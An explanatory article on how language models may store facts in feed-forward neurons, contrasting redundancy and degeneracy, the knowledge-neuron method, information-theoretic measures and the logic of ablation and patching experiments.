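# Degeneracy and Redundancy in How Language Models Store Facts

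## What it means for a language model to store a fact in neurons

A language model is a neural network that learns, from large amounts of text, to predict missing or upcoming words. In the process it also learns facts. Given "The capital of Tanzania is", for example, a model may well continue with "Dodoma". The fact must be stored somewhere in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, because the model has no database to consult. One way to look for it is to switch off some neurons and check whether the model still gives the answer. The model may still answer "Dodoma" when either of two groups of neurons is switched off alone, but fail when both are off.

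Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, use an invented example to explain behaviour they reported in several models. Ten neurons matter to a fact. Suppressing neurons 1 and 2, or neurons 3, 4 and 5, has little effect on the probability of the right answer, but suppressing all five lowers it sharply. (Their sample question is about Tanzania's capital, but they do not publish such groups for it.) They conclude that both groups store the same fact. Because each group may also help with other facts, they call this degeneracy, a term from biology for overlap between parts that are not exact copies of one another.

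That conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, because a neuron can affect an answer without storing the fact. How much we can conclude from the puzzle depends on what a neuron does inside a transformer, the network design behind most language models, and on what researchers measure when they call a neuron a "knowledge neuron".

### Layers and neurons

A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, twelve in a small model such as BERT-base and 32 in LLaMA 3.1 8B. A layer does not replace the vector. It computes two more vectors and adds them on:

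$$h' = h + a + m$$

Here $h$ is the vector that arrives at a token's position. The attention part of the layer supplies $a$, which brings in information from other positions in the text. The feed-forward part, also called the MLP, then supplies $m$. It works on each position separately, after attention has added $a$. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, write the layer this way, leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. What an early layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, so parts of the model many layers apart can contribute to the same answer.

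The neurons in question are the hidden units of the feed-forward layer. Each has a vector of input weights $k_i$ and a vector of output weights $v_i$. The neuron multiplies the incoming vector $x$ with its input weights, number by number, and sums the products. A simple non-linear function $f$ turns the sum into the neuron's activation. (One common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero.) The activation then sets how much of the output vector the neuron adds:

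$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i + b$$

The last term, $b$, is a constant. Suppression sets one activation to zero, which removes its term from the sum and leaves the layer's other terms unchanged. But later layers then receive a different input, which may change their activations.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva et al., 2020) proposed that this sum works like a memory. Each neuron's input weights are a key that matches some pattern in the text, and its output weights are the value that the layer retrieves when the key matches. Geva and colleagues tested the idea on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They took 160 of its 65,536 neurons, collected the 25 pieces of text that activated each one most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for something in common. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. The pattern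 was often a shared last word in the lower layers, and more often a topic, such as television shows, in the upper layers.

The evidence about the values is weaker. Geva and colleagues turned each output vector into a prediction of the next word and compared it with the word that followed the neuron's strongest trigger text. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but matched in up to 3.5 per cent of cases in higher layers. That is far above the 0.0004 per cent expected by chance, but most neurons do not simply look up the next word.

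Neurons also work in combination. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the 4,096 neurons in each layer. In at least about 68 per cent of cases, the word that a layer ranked highest was not the top-ranked word of any single neuron in it. The key-value description is still in use, for example in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). It describes how a feed-forward layer computes, and does not imply that each fact has its own slot. Hochman and colleagues go further and call the view that facts sit in specific feed-forward layers simplistic and misleading.

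### From scores to answers

After the last layer the model compares the final vector with an output vector for every token in its vocabulary. Each comparison yields a score, the token's logit. A function called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Suppose that only three tokens are possible answers, with logits of 8 for Dodoma, 5 for Dar es Salaam and 2 for Arusha. Softmax gives Dodoma a probability of about 0.95. The logit margin, which here is Dodoma's logit minus Dar es Salaam's, is 3. If we suppress a neuron that had been adding 2 to Dodoma's logit and nothing to the others, the margin shrinks to 1 and the probability falls to 0.72, though Dodoma is still the top answer. If Dodoma's logit had started at 12, the same suppression would have lowered its probability from 0.999 to 0.993, which many experimenters would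 report as no effect.

The early work on knowledge neurons measured probabilities. When a model gives its answer a probability close to 1, damage to the model may barely change that probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a logit difference is often more informative for this kind of measurement.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, introduced the term. They worked with BERT-base, a model that fills in blanks, and gave it questions such as "The capital of Ireland is __". With 3,072 neurons in each of 12 layers there are some 37,000 candidates. To rank them, Dai and colleagues adapted a technique called integrated gradients, which comes from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The score of neuron $i$ in layer $l$ is

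$$\mathrm{Attr}(w_i^{(l)}) = \bar{w}_i^{(l)} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P_x(\alpha\, \bar{w}_i^{(l)})}{\partial w_i^{(l)}}\, d\alpha$$

where $\bar{w}_i^{(l)}$ is the neuron's normal activation on prompt $x$ and $P_x$ is the probability of the correct answer, given the activation that the experimenter assigns to the neuron. In words: start with the neuron at zero and turn it up gradually to its normal level. At each point, measure how steeply the probability of the right answer is rising, and add up these slopes along the way. (Dai and colleagues used 20 steps.) The total is the change in probability that the neuron brings about. Measuring the slope only once, at the normal level, would be cheaper, but where the model is already nearly certain the slope is close to zero even for a neuron that did much to make it so.

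Integrated gradients has a property called completeness, which means that the inputs' scores add up to the difference between the output at the end of the path and the output at its start. If only one input changes along the path, its score equals the whole difference. As written, the formula of Dai and colleagues therefore measures how much the model's output probability would drop if the neuron being scored were set to zero and the rest of the network ran as usual.

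A method that changes one neuron at a time tends to underrate neurons that have a substitute. If two neurons can stand in for each other, the probability of the right answer might be 0.90 with both on, 0.88 with either one off, and 0.10 with both off. Each neuron would then score only 0.02, although the pair accounts for 0.80. The cut-off partly offsets this because it is relative. A neuron passes if it reaches a fifth of the highest score for the prompt, so when every score is low, neurons with little individual effect still pass.

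A second filter removes neurons that respond to wording. Dai and colleagues gave the model each fact in about nine phrasings on average and kept the neurons shared by most of them. Over 27,738 facts, this left an average of 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. They adjusted the filter until the average fell between two and five, so little can be concluded from how small that number is. The overlap between facts is more informative. Pairs of facts with the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for pairs with different relations.

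Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 29.03 per cent in relative terms, and doubling their activations raised it by an average of 31.17 per cent. A 29 per cent fall would take a probability of 0.90 to about 0.64, which would still leave the correct answer as the model's first choice. The effect is large for a handful of neurons out of 37,000, but not large enough to erase the fact.

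Dai and colleagues tried to rewrite facts by editing the output weights of about four knowledge neurons, subtracting the vector of the old answer and adding eight times the vector of a new one. The model stopped giving the old answer in 48.5 per cent of cases and gave the new one in 34.4 per cent, compared with 4.7 per cent and zero when randomly chosen neurons were edited. The old answer therefore persisted in about half the cases, even though the edit targeted the neurons thought to express it. Either something else in the model supported that answer or the edit was too crude. The paper leaves open how knowledge neurons interact, and later work has questioned whether the method identifies the same neurons when a question is reworded.

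### Active, necessary, sufficient

Much of the confusion in this field comes from failing to distinguish three claims: that a neuron is active when the model recalls a fact, that the model needs the neuron to recall the fact, and that the neuron is enough for recall.

Activity is the weakest of these. Hundreds of neurons per layer are active on any input, most for reasons unrelated to the fact. As a baseline, Dai and colleagues picked neurons by activation alone, with the same filters, and got about as many per fact (3.96). Setting those neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by only 1.47 per cent. They were also strongly active on random text, which suggests that they serve some general function.

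A neuron is necessary if the model fails without it. Suppressing the neuron tests this, but it is easy to infer too much from the result, whether or not the model fails. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a toy example of a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention component copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". The model can't give the answer without the attention component, so the component is necessary, even though it only copies a word and holds no information about prizes.

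The opposite mistake is to conclude that a suppressed part had no role because the answer survived. Heimersheim and Nanda compare two simple circuits. In the first, the output needs both A and B, so removing either one breaks it, and when both are missing, restoring only one doesn't bring the answer back. In the second, either A or B is enough, so removing one has no visible effect, but when both are missing, restoring either one brings the answer back. Tests of necessity and tests of sufficiency can therefore give opposite results for the same component. The Dodoma puzzle looks like the second circuit, in that neither group is necessary by itself and each may be sufficient.

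To say that a set of neurons or layers stores a fact ought to mean that the set suffices for the model to produce it. Tests of sufficiency differ in how much of the rest of the model they leave running. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a protein model, applies a strict test by switching off every component except a chosen subset and checking whether that subset reproduces the behaviour. For a fact, the subset would have to include whatever lets the model process the question, so four neurons could hardly pass. In the usual, milder test, researchers run the model on a prompt it answers correctly, save the activations of the chosen part, and paste them into a run on an altered prompt. If the right answer returns, the part was sufficient to restore it. But the pasted activations were computed with every earlier layer intact, and some of the work may have happened in those layers.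 Doubling a neuron's activation, as Dai and colleagues did, gives even weaker evidence, because everything else in the model is still running.

Setting a neuron's activation to zero removes everything the neuron was contributing, and Heimersheim and Nanda observe that zero has no special meaning for the network. On the prompt "The Colosseum is in", such an ablation (switching a part off) may disturb how the network represents the landmark, the language of the sentence, or the fact that the sentence is about a place. Replacing the activations with those from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark.

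The puzzle involves two groups of neurons, A and B. The model fails when both are off and succeeds when either is on, so each group is sufficient given the rest of the model. This doesn't show that each group contains "Dodoma". Group A might carry the city's name, or it might make capitals in general more likely, which is enough once other neurons have narrowed the options to Tanzania. One could start to distinguish these possibilities by switching B off and giving A the activations it has on "The capital of Kenya is". If A only makes capitals more likely, the model should still answer "Dodoma".

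## Redundancy and degeneracy defined and measured

Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally gave the biological idea of degeneracy a general form in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* (2001). They call elements degenerate if they differ in structure but can perform the same function or produce the same output. Redundancy means that identical elements perform the same function. A house with two identical boilers has redundant heating, while a house with a boiler and a wood stove has degenerate heating. The boiler or the stove alone can keep the rooms warm, but only the boiler supplies hot water and only the stove can be used for cooking.

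*Brain's Best Kept Secret*, an article on degeneracy in neuroscience, gives the genetic code as the classical example. Cells build proteins by reading genes three letters at a time. There are 64 of these triplets, called codons, and only 20 standard amino acids, so several codons can specify the same amino acid (leucine has six). The codons differ in structure but give the same result, which fits the definition of degeneracy. How their functions differ is less obvious, since a codon for leucine doesn't normally specify a second amino acid. Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, cite research on bacteria in which a change in the environment revealed that codons for the same amino acid affected protein levels differently. Degenerate parts can therefore look like copies of each other until someone tests them under other conditions.

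Edelman and Gally's examples range from the genetic code to social communication, where people can convey one message in countless ways. Kelso (2012), in *Multistability and metastability*, adds that different combinations of muscles can produce the same movement. He also describes the complementary property, multifunctionality, in which one structure plays several roles. For example, some frontal and parietal brain regions help control perception and also take part in other executive functions. A structure can be multifunctional even if no other structure can replace it.

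Other researchers define redundancy and degeneracy differently, and some treat them as synonyms. Kocaoglu and Alexander describe degeneracy as a component that normally does something else taking over after damage. Chen and colleagues instead claim that, in language models, both groups of neurons store the fact all along. An experiment that only checks whether the model still answers correctly may not distinguish a takeover from a duplicate that was already there.

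### The measures of Tononi, Sporns and Edelman

Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1999), in *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks*, had already tried to turn the distinction into numbers. They used mutual information, which measures how much one can learn about one variable by observing another. It builds on entropy, the uncertainty in a variable:

$$H(A) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

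Here $p_i$ is the probability of the variable's $i$-th value. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has zero. The mutual information between a set of elements $A$ and an output $O$ is

$$MI(A;O) = H(A) + H(O) - H(A,O)$$

where $H(A,O)$ is the entropy of the two taken together. If $A$ and $O$ are independent, the joint entropy is the sum of the separate entropies and the mutual information is zero. If $O$ is a fair coin and $A$ always matches it, all three entropies are 1 bit, and so is the mutual information.

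Mutual information is symmetric, so it can't distinguish whether $A$ drives $O$, $O$ drives $A$, or something else drives both. Tononi and colleagues therefore inject random noise, uncorrelated across elements, into a chosen subset of the system and measure how much of the resulting variation shows up in the output. A superscript $P$ marks mutual information measured under this perturbation. In a transformer, the equivalent would be to add random noise to the activations of chosen neurons and measure how much information the model's answers carry about that noise.

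For a system $X$ of $n$ elements, the redundancy with respect to an output $O$ is

$$R(X;O) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} MI^P(X_j^1;O) - MI^P(X;O)$$

The term $X_j^1$ is the $j$-th subset of size one, which is a single element. The formula adds up the information each element conveys about the output by itself and subtracts the information they all convey together. Information that two elements both convey appears twice in the sum but only once in the subtracted term.

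Degeneracy looks at subsets of every size:

$$D_N(X;O) = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left[\left\langle MI^P(X_j^k;O)\right\rangle - \frac{k}{n}\,MI^P(X;O)\right]$$

Here $X_j^k$ is the $j$-th subset of size $k$, and the angle brackets denote an average over all subsets of that size. The term $\frac{k}{n}MI^P(X;O)$ is the information a subset of size $k$ would convey if information grew in proportion to the number of elements. Each square bracket measures how much more than this subsets of that size convey on average. Degeneracy is high if any half of a system conveys nearly all the information that the whole does.

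An equivalent version of the formula is closer to the puzzle about neuron groups. It splits the system into a subset and its remainder, and asks how much the two sides duplicate each other:

$$D_N(X;O) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left\langle MI^P(X_j^k;O) + MI^P(X\setminus X_j^k;O) - MI^P(X;O)\right\rangle$$

*A New Computationally Efficient Measure of Topological Redundancy* (Albert, DasGupta and colleagues, 2011) restates this version and the redundancy formula. It prints a plain sum over subsets where its text calls for an average, but the two versions of degeneracy agree only if the average is used.

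### Two tiny systems, and a larger one

Suppose the output is one random bit and two units each copy it. Each unit alone conveys 1 bit about the output, for a total of 2 bits. Together they convey only 1 bit, because the second unit duplicates the first. The redundancy is the difference, 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

Now suppose the two units are independent random bits and the output is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Knowing one bit leaves the output at even odds, so each unit alone provides 0 bits of information about it. Both together determine the output, which is 1 bit of information, so the redundancy is 0 − 1 = −1 bit.

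A negative value means that the units convey more together than the sum of what they convey separately, which is called synergy. Harder, Salge and Polani (2012) use the exclusive-or to show that this kind of difference does not measure redundancy alone, because synergy counts toward it with the opposite sign. Redundancy and synergy can also cancel. Suppose both units hold a shared bit, each also holds a private bit, and the output consists of the shared bit and the exclusive-or of the private ones. Each unit conveys 1 bit by itself and the two together convey 2, so the formula gives zero even though the system contains both redundancy and synergy.

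These values assume ordinary mutual information, with both units varying at once. The perturbed measure can give a different result because noise enters only the subset under test. If one of the exclusive-or bits stays fixed while the other flips at random, every flip changes the output, so the flipped bit conveys 1 bit. The same is true of its partner, so the redundancy becomes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Both calculations use the same wiring and differ only in whether the other unit varies during the test. Suppression experiments on language models have the same weakness, since they hold some neurons at zero while testing what the others can do.

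With only two elements the measures can't separate redundancy from degeneracy. Setting $n = 2$ in the formulas makes degeneracy exactly half of redundancy, whatever the elements do. The difference appears in larger systems. Take four units that each convey 3 bits about the output, again using ordinary mutual information:

| What the four units hold | Bits conveyed by all four | Redundancy | Degeneracy |
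|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate bits, with no overlap | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| The same 3 bits in every unit | 3 | 9 | 4.5 |
| A different shared bit for each pair of units | 6 | 6 | 5 |

In the last row, a single unit conveys 3 bits on average, a pair 5, and a set of three all 6. The proportional shares would be 1.5, 3 and 4.5, so the excesses are 1.5, 2 and 1.5, which give a degeneracy score of 5. Partial overlap gives more degeneracy and less redundancy than copying does. But the copies still score 4.5 on degeneracy, so a high score does not by itself rule out plain duplication, and one has to compare it with the redundancy score.

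Whitacre (2010), in *Degeneracy*, describes degenerate components as both functionally redundant and functionally independent, which fits the last row of the table. He reports that whenever Tononi and colleagues increased degeneracy in simulated neural networks, the networks' complexity rose sharply. Complexity, a measure that combines specialisation with integration, stayed low when neurons fired independently and when they all fired together.

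### Why nobody computes these measures for a whole language model

The formulas average over all subsets of a system, and the number of subsets doubles with each added element. Albert and colleagues note that a network of 100 nodes already has more than $10^{30}$ ways of splitting in two. For the roughly 37,000 feed-forward neurons of BERT-base, the number of splits has more than 11,000 digits. Sampling some of the splits would help, but each entropy must still be estimated from observed activity, and a large set of neurons has far more possible states than any experiment could observe. Kocaoglu and Alexander ran into this problem when they went from 10 nodes to 100. With more than about 20 perturbed nodes, their entropy estimates reached an upper limit, and they concluded that the calculation is infeasible even for moderately sized networks.

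In smaller simulations, Kocaoglu and Alexander built random networks of ten on/off nodes, used five as the output, and cut connections to see how degeneracy changed. Measured degeneracy rose, although cutting connections should destroy alternative routes. This happened because isolated nodes had frozen in one state, and the measure could not distinguish a frozen output from one that stayed the same because the network was robust. When they gave every node a small chance of flipping at random, degeneracy fell as they cut more connections. Some individual networks still had negative values, which have no clear biological meaning.

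Albert and colleagues point out that the redundancy score is a single number for the whole system and does not identify which elements are redundant. Someone who wants to edit or delete a fact needs to know which neurons to change, and even a correct score would not provide that information.

### Measurements of redundancy and synergy in language models

Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, keeps overlap and synergy apart. It divides what two variables $X$ and $Y$ convey about a target $A$ into four non-negative amounts: what only $X$ conveys, what only $Y$ conveys, what both convey (redundancy), and what appears only when one has both (synergy). *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) defines the synergy as what remains after subtracting the other amounts from the total:

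$$\mathrm{Syn} = I(A;X,Y) - \mathrm{Uni}_X - \mathrm{Uni}_Y - \mathrm{Red}$$

Here $I$ is mutual information again. Since $X$ alone conveys $\mathrm{Uni}_X + \mathrm{Red}$ and $Y$ conveys $\mathrm{Uni}_Y + \mathrm{Red}$, adding the two and subtracting the total leaves $\mathrm{Red} - \mathrm{Syn}$. The exclusive-or result is −1 because there is no redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the same ambiguity of sign as its reason for using the decomposition. The method requires a definition of redundant information, and researchers use more than one.

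*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) studies attention heads, the separate units within a transformer's attention layers, using a version of information decomposition that tracks information over time. It records the heads' activity on prompts from six categories of cognitive task, scores every pair for synergy and redundancy, and ranks the heads. Synergy dominated in the middle layers, and redundancy in the early and late ones. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports that switching off the synergistic heads did disproportionately more harm on complex tasks than switching off the redundant ones.

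That result would follow if redundant heads have substitutes, but also if those heads matter less for the tasks. The method also reveals little about facts, because it reduces each head's output at each token to the length of its output vector, which discards the vector's direction and with it most of the content. Two heads' output lengths could rise and fall together even if one head promotes "Paris" and the other promotes a comma. The analysis compares heads in pairs because a full decomposition over all heads is intractable, so it could miss a substitute that consists of several heads acting together.

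"Redundancy" also has a slightly different meaning here than in the Dodoma puzzle. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026), which scores pairs of heads in a similar way, defines its redundancy score as the information that two heads share at one step and still share at the next. Two heads could score highly even if neither could supply an answer with the other removed.

### From information to suppression

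Experiments that switch parts off test more directly whether a network has backups. Ay and Krakauer (2006) developed information measures for such knockouts in biological networks and separated two aspects of robustness: how much a node contributes to the network's function, and how much that function changes after the node is removed. Both matter because a part that never contributed anything can also be removed without loss, and it would be odd to say that the network had a backup for it.

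Removing several parts together gives further evidence. In neuroscience, damage to two areas can cause a larger deficit than the sum of the separate deficits, and *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* (2020) attributes this to degeneracy, since several structures can support one function. The inference is less secure in language models because softmax can turn equal drops in logit into very unequal drops in probability. The probability of the correct answer can therefore collapse after the second suppression even if the model doesn't contain two complete stores of the fact.

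To see what suppression can reveal, imagine two sets of neurons, A and B, and a model that normally gives the capitals of France, Japan and Canada correctly. The table lists the capitals the model can still give:

| Arrangement | A off | B off | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | Paris, Tokyo, Ottawa | Paris, Tokyo, Ottawa | None |
| Degenerate sets | Paris, Ottawa | Paris, Tokyo | None |
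| Distributed storage | None | None | None |
| Several facts per set, no overlap | Ottawa | Paris, Tokyo | None |

With degenerate sets, either A or B can supply Paris, but only A supplies Tokyo and only B supplies Ottawa. With distributed storage, each answer needs both sets, just as the exclusive-or needs both bits. In the last row, A holds Paris and Tokyo, and B holds Ottawa. A is multifunctional because it supplies more than one fact, but no other set can replace it.

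Testing only France would not distinguish exact copies from degenerate sets, because in both cases Paris survives when either set is suppressed alone and disappears when both are. The two arrangements differ in their results for Tokyo and Ottawa. Chen and colleagues' invented example has the same limitation as testing only France, since all its suppression results concern a single fact. Testing only joint suppression would reveal even less, because it gives the same result in all four rows.

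A claim of degeneracy therefore needs three pieces of evidence. Each set must be enough for the model to recall the fact while the other set is off and the rest of the model is running. Switching off all the sets together must destroy recall; if it doesn't, either the fact is also stored elsewhere or the sets never stored it. Each set must also do something its substitute can't, so that removing it impairs something else the model does. The 2023 and 2025 definitions of degenerate knowledge neurons are based on the results of suppressing neurons, not on the formulas of Tononi and colleagues.

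The tests also need controls. If suppressing A and B together also stops the model from naming the capital of Spain and forming sentences, the loss of Paris may just reflect general damage. Suppressing the same number of randomly chosen neurons gives a useful comparison. The sets should also exclude irrelevant neurons. If two neurons are enough to produce Paris, a set that adds fifty irrelevant ones is also enough, but any other functions the set has may belong entirely to those fifty. Removing neurons one at a time and checking whether the rest still suffice would reveal which ones are unnecessary.

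The requirement that a set of neurons also do other work is easy to meet. Dai and colleagues found that facts with the same relation often share knowledge neurons, so a set that served only one fact would be surprising. Structural difference is also easy to find, since two neurons in a trained network almost never have identical weights. Sufficiency is much harder to establish, because a real set of neurons may only slightly raise the score of the right answer, whereas each set in the table either supplies a capital or doesn't.

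### Degeneracy of weights

Degeneracy has a separate meaning in singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning that Sumio Watanabe developed. There it means that many different settings of a network's weights can give exactly the same function. For example, if we double the input weights of a feed-forward ReLU neuron and halve its output weights, its activation doubles, but what it adds to the residual stream stays the same. The same holds for any other positive factor, so this neuron alone allows infinitely many equivalent settings. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their weights, also leaves the function unchanged.

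Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss, a measure of the model's errors. Equivalent weight settings form continuous paths along which neither the loss nor any answer changes. This kind of degeneracy does not imply that a fact has a substitute store. If a model depended on a single neuron for Dodoma, we could rescale that neuron's weights in infinitely many ways without changing the answer, but the model would still lose the answer if we switched the neuron off.

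*Brain's Best Kept Secret* describes a similar case in biology. Eve Marder studies the small neural circuit behind the pyloric rhythm, a pattern of firing in the digestive system of crustaceans. Two model circuits with completely different ion-channel and synapse properties produced the same firing pattern, and recordings from animals confirmed that varying structures can produce the same rhythm. Neuroscientists call this degeneracy too, but the comparison is between whole circuits, neither of which is a backup within the other, so it doesn't show which parts either circuit could lose.

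The two meanings are connected. If a model has two stores for a fact, weakening one may hardly change the answer, so the loss on that fact is nearly flat in that direction. If the stores are exact copies, the loss on everything else may be flat too. If they are degenerate, the loss on other things should rise, because the model also used the weakened store for them. A flat direction in the overall loss is therefore poor evidence for degenerate stores, and rescaling a single ReLU neuron produces a flat direction without any second store.

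## Why several neuron sets can produce the same answer

The residual stream is a running sum, so if we ignore layer normalisation and a neuron's effects on later layers, each neuron simply raises or lowers the logit margin between the correct answer and a rival. The model answers correctly when the total margin is above zero. If it has learned a fact well, the margin may be far enough above zero that the model can lose several neurons' contributions and still answer correctly, and it may not matter much which ones it loses.

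### Losing one neuron and losing two

Suppose that Dodoma and Dar es Salaam are the only possible answers. Softmax then depends on nothing except the margin $m$ between them, and the probability of Dodoma is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

Two neurons each add 3 to the margin between two cities, and nothing else in the model favours either city, so the margin is 6. In a hypothetical second pair, one neuron is a true backup for the other, so either can keep the margin at 6 on its own.

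| Neurons left on | Additive pair: margin | Additive pair: probability | Backup pair: margin | Backup pair: probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Both | 6 | 0.998 | 6 | 0.998 |
| One | 3 | 0.953 | 6 | 0.998 |
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the additive pair, removing each neuron lowers the margin by 3, but the first removal lowers the probability by 0.045 and the second by 0.453. An experimenter who ignores changes of less than five percentage points would see no effect from removing either neuron alone and a large drop from removing both, just as with the backup pair. A sudden drop in probability therefore doesn't establish that the model has two stores.

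Addition can also reproduce the invented example of Chen, Cao and colleagues, in which the model still answers correctly without neurons 1 and 2, or without neurons 3, 4 and 5, but not without all five. If each of the five neurons adds 3 to the margin and the rest of the model favours Dar es Salaam by 3, the margin is 12 with all five active. Removing neurons 1 and 2 lowers it to 6, and the probability of Dodoma is then 0.998. Removing neurons 3, 4 and 5 instead lowers it to 3, for a probability of 0.953. Removing all five lowers it to −3, for a probability of 0.047.

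Any two of the five neurons are enough for a correct answer, so the neurons don't form two distinct groups. Neurons 1 and 3 would make just as good a "store" as neurons 1 and 2, and there are ten ways to divide the five into a pair and a trio. Switching off neurons 1 and 3, one from each supposed group, would show this. If the groups were separate stores that each needed all their members, both would now be broken and the model should fail. In the additive case, the margin is still 6, so the model still answers correctly.

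### OR, AND and additive contributions

Heimersheim and Nanda name their two simple circuits after logic gates: AND if the output needs both parts, OR if either is enough. In an additive arrangement each part contributes its own share. One number separates the three. Let $D_A$ be the fall in the margin when part A is off, $D_B$ the fall when B is off, and $D_{AB}$ the fall when both are. The interaction between the parts is

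$$I_{AB} = D_{AB} - D_A - D_B$$

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, use a general form of this quantity that covers any number of parts. With a starting margin of 6, the three arrangements give:

| Arrangement | Both on | One off | Both off | Interaction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OR | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| AND | 6 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Additive | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The same calculation on probabilities gives the additive pair an interaction of about 0.41, because 0.498 is much more than twice 0.045. The pair would then look like a backup arrangement.

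Experimenters rarely measure every combination. Most either remove parts from a working run (called noising when the replacement activations come from an altered prompt) or restore parts to a broken run (denoising). In the table, a removal test compares "one off" with "both on", and a restoration test compares "one off" with "both off". Removal therefore misses OR parts and restoration misses AND parts, but both reveal additive parts.

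In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) turned this into a procedure for sorting connections. They search a model once by removal and once by restoration, then compare the connections each search finds. They label a connection AND if only removal finds it, OR if only restoration does, and additive if both do. This takes only two searches, whereas testing every combination of connections would be infeasible in a real model.

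One test of this logic used a tiny transformer with two attention heads that each output 1. The network applied a non-linear function to the sum of their outputs, $x$. With $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ it behaves as AND, since the result is 1 only if both heads are on, and with $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ it behaves as OR. On the OR network, a greedy search that discards parts one by one kept only one head, and the search order determined which. A gradient method that scores each head while the other is still running kept neither. Knowledge-neuron scores can miss interchangeable neurons in the same way.

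The procedure was then applied to GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on the task of supplying the missing name in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The OR connections into a given part almost always came from components with the same function, and the AND connections from components with different functions. Additive connections contributed the most to the output. The greedy search found nearly equal numbers of all three types, but the other two search methods found far fewer OR connections, so we can't tell from these counts how much of GPT-2 small is redundant. The other two tasks involved grammatical agreement and comparing years, so none of the three tested recall of facts.

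The choice of metric can also produce the wrong label. Chen, Yang and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Like the probabilities themselves, it hardly changes when the model starts out nearly certain. For the additive pair above, the divergence from the original output is about 0.04 after one removal and 0.68 after two. Restoring one neuron to the fully broken run changes the output by 0.86. With a cut-off of 0.1, a search that scores neurons one at a time would miss both neurons when removing them but find both when restoring them, so it would label this additive pair OR. The distortion is probably smaller on the name task, where GPT-2 small has an average margin of only 2.57, but a model that knows a capital well may start with a much larger margin.

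*CLUE* (2025), a method for making models forget chosen information, handles additive parts cautiously. It treats them as OR parts when the aim is to forget something, so all of them must be removed, and as AND parts when the aim is to keep something, so all of them must stay.

### Overdetermined causes

Philosophers call an effect overdetermined if, as in the OR case, it has several causes and each would have been enough by itself. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy shatter a bottle by throwing rocks at it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so if a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither rock counts as a cause. Suppressing neurons one at a time applies the same definition, so in the OR case it misses neurons that are each enough to produce the answer.

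Mueller describes how this could happen. Two neurons feed a third component whose output levels off, so either neuron alone can bring it close to its maximum, and the other then adds little. For example, one neuron might respond to geographical terms and the other to political terms, while the third component promotes the names of countries. The two neurons would be interchangeable on questions containing both kinds of term, but only one would be active on other questions. That would count as degeneracy, but it would not mean that either neuron holds a fact about a particular country.

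In a related case, called preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle a moment before Billy's would have. The equivalent in a language model is self-repair, where a later part changes its output after an earlier one is removed. Preemption is easier to discover than simultaneous causes, because an experimenter can remove the known part and look for others that now matter. With simultaneous causes, the experimenter has no known part to start from.

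Mueller, whose paper mainly argues that researchers overlook redundant causes, concedes that as of 2024 nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several causes in a neural network produce one effect, their contributions usually add up, so each has a measurable effect that a search can find. To catch redundant causes, Mueller suggests both suppressing a neuron where it is active and forcing it to be active where it normally isn't, to see whether the behaviour appears.

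Preemption has firmer support. In the name task, three attention heads in GPT-2 small normally copy the right name to the output. Gong and colleagues report that removing all three lowers the margin by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three and the eight together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. They measured this on the margin, so softmax can't explain it. Removing other sets of three heads, matched to the originals for depth and damage, did not expose the same backups.

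Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component when only per-component measurements on the intact model are used. Even accurate scores for individual neurons may therefore fail to reveal a backup. But the components they studied are attention heads that copy a name already present in the sentence, and the findings may not apply to neurons that help supply a fact from the weights.

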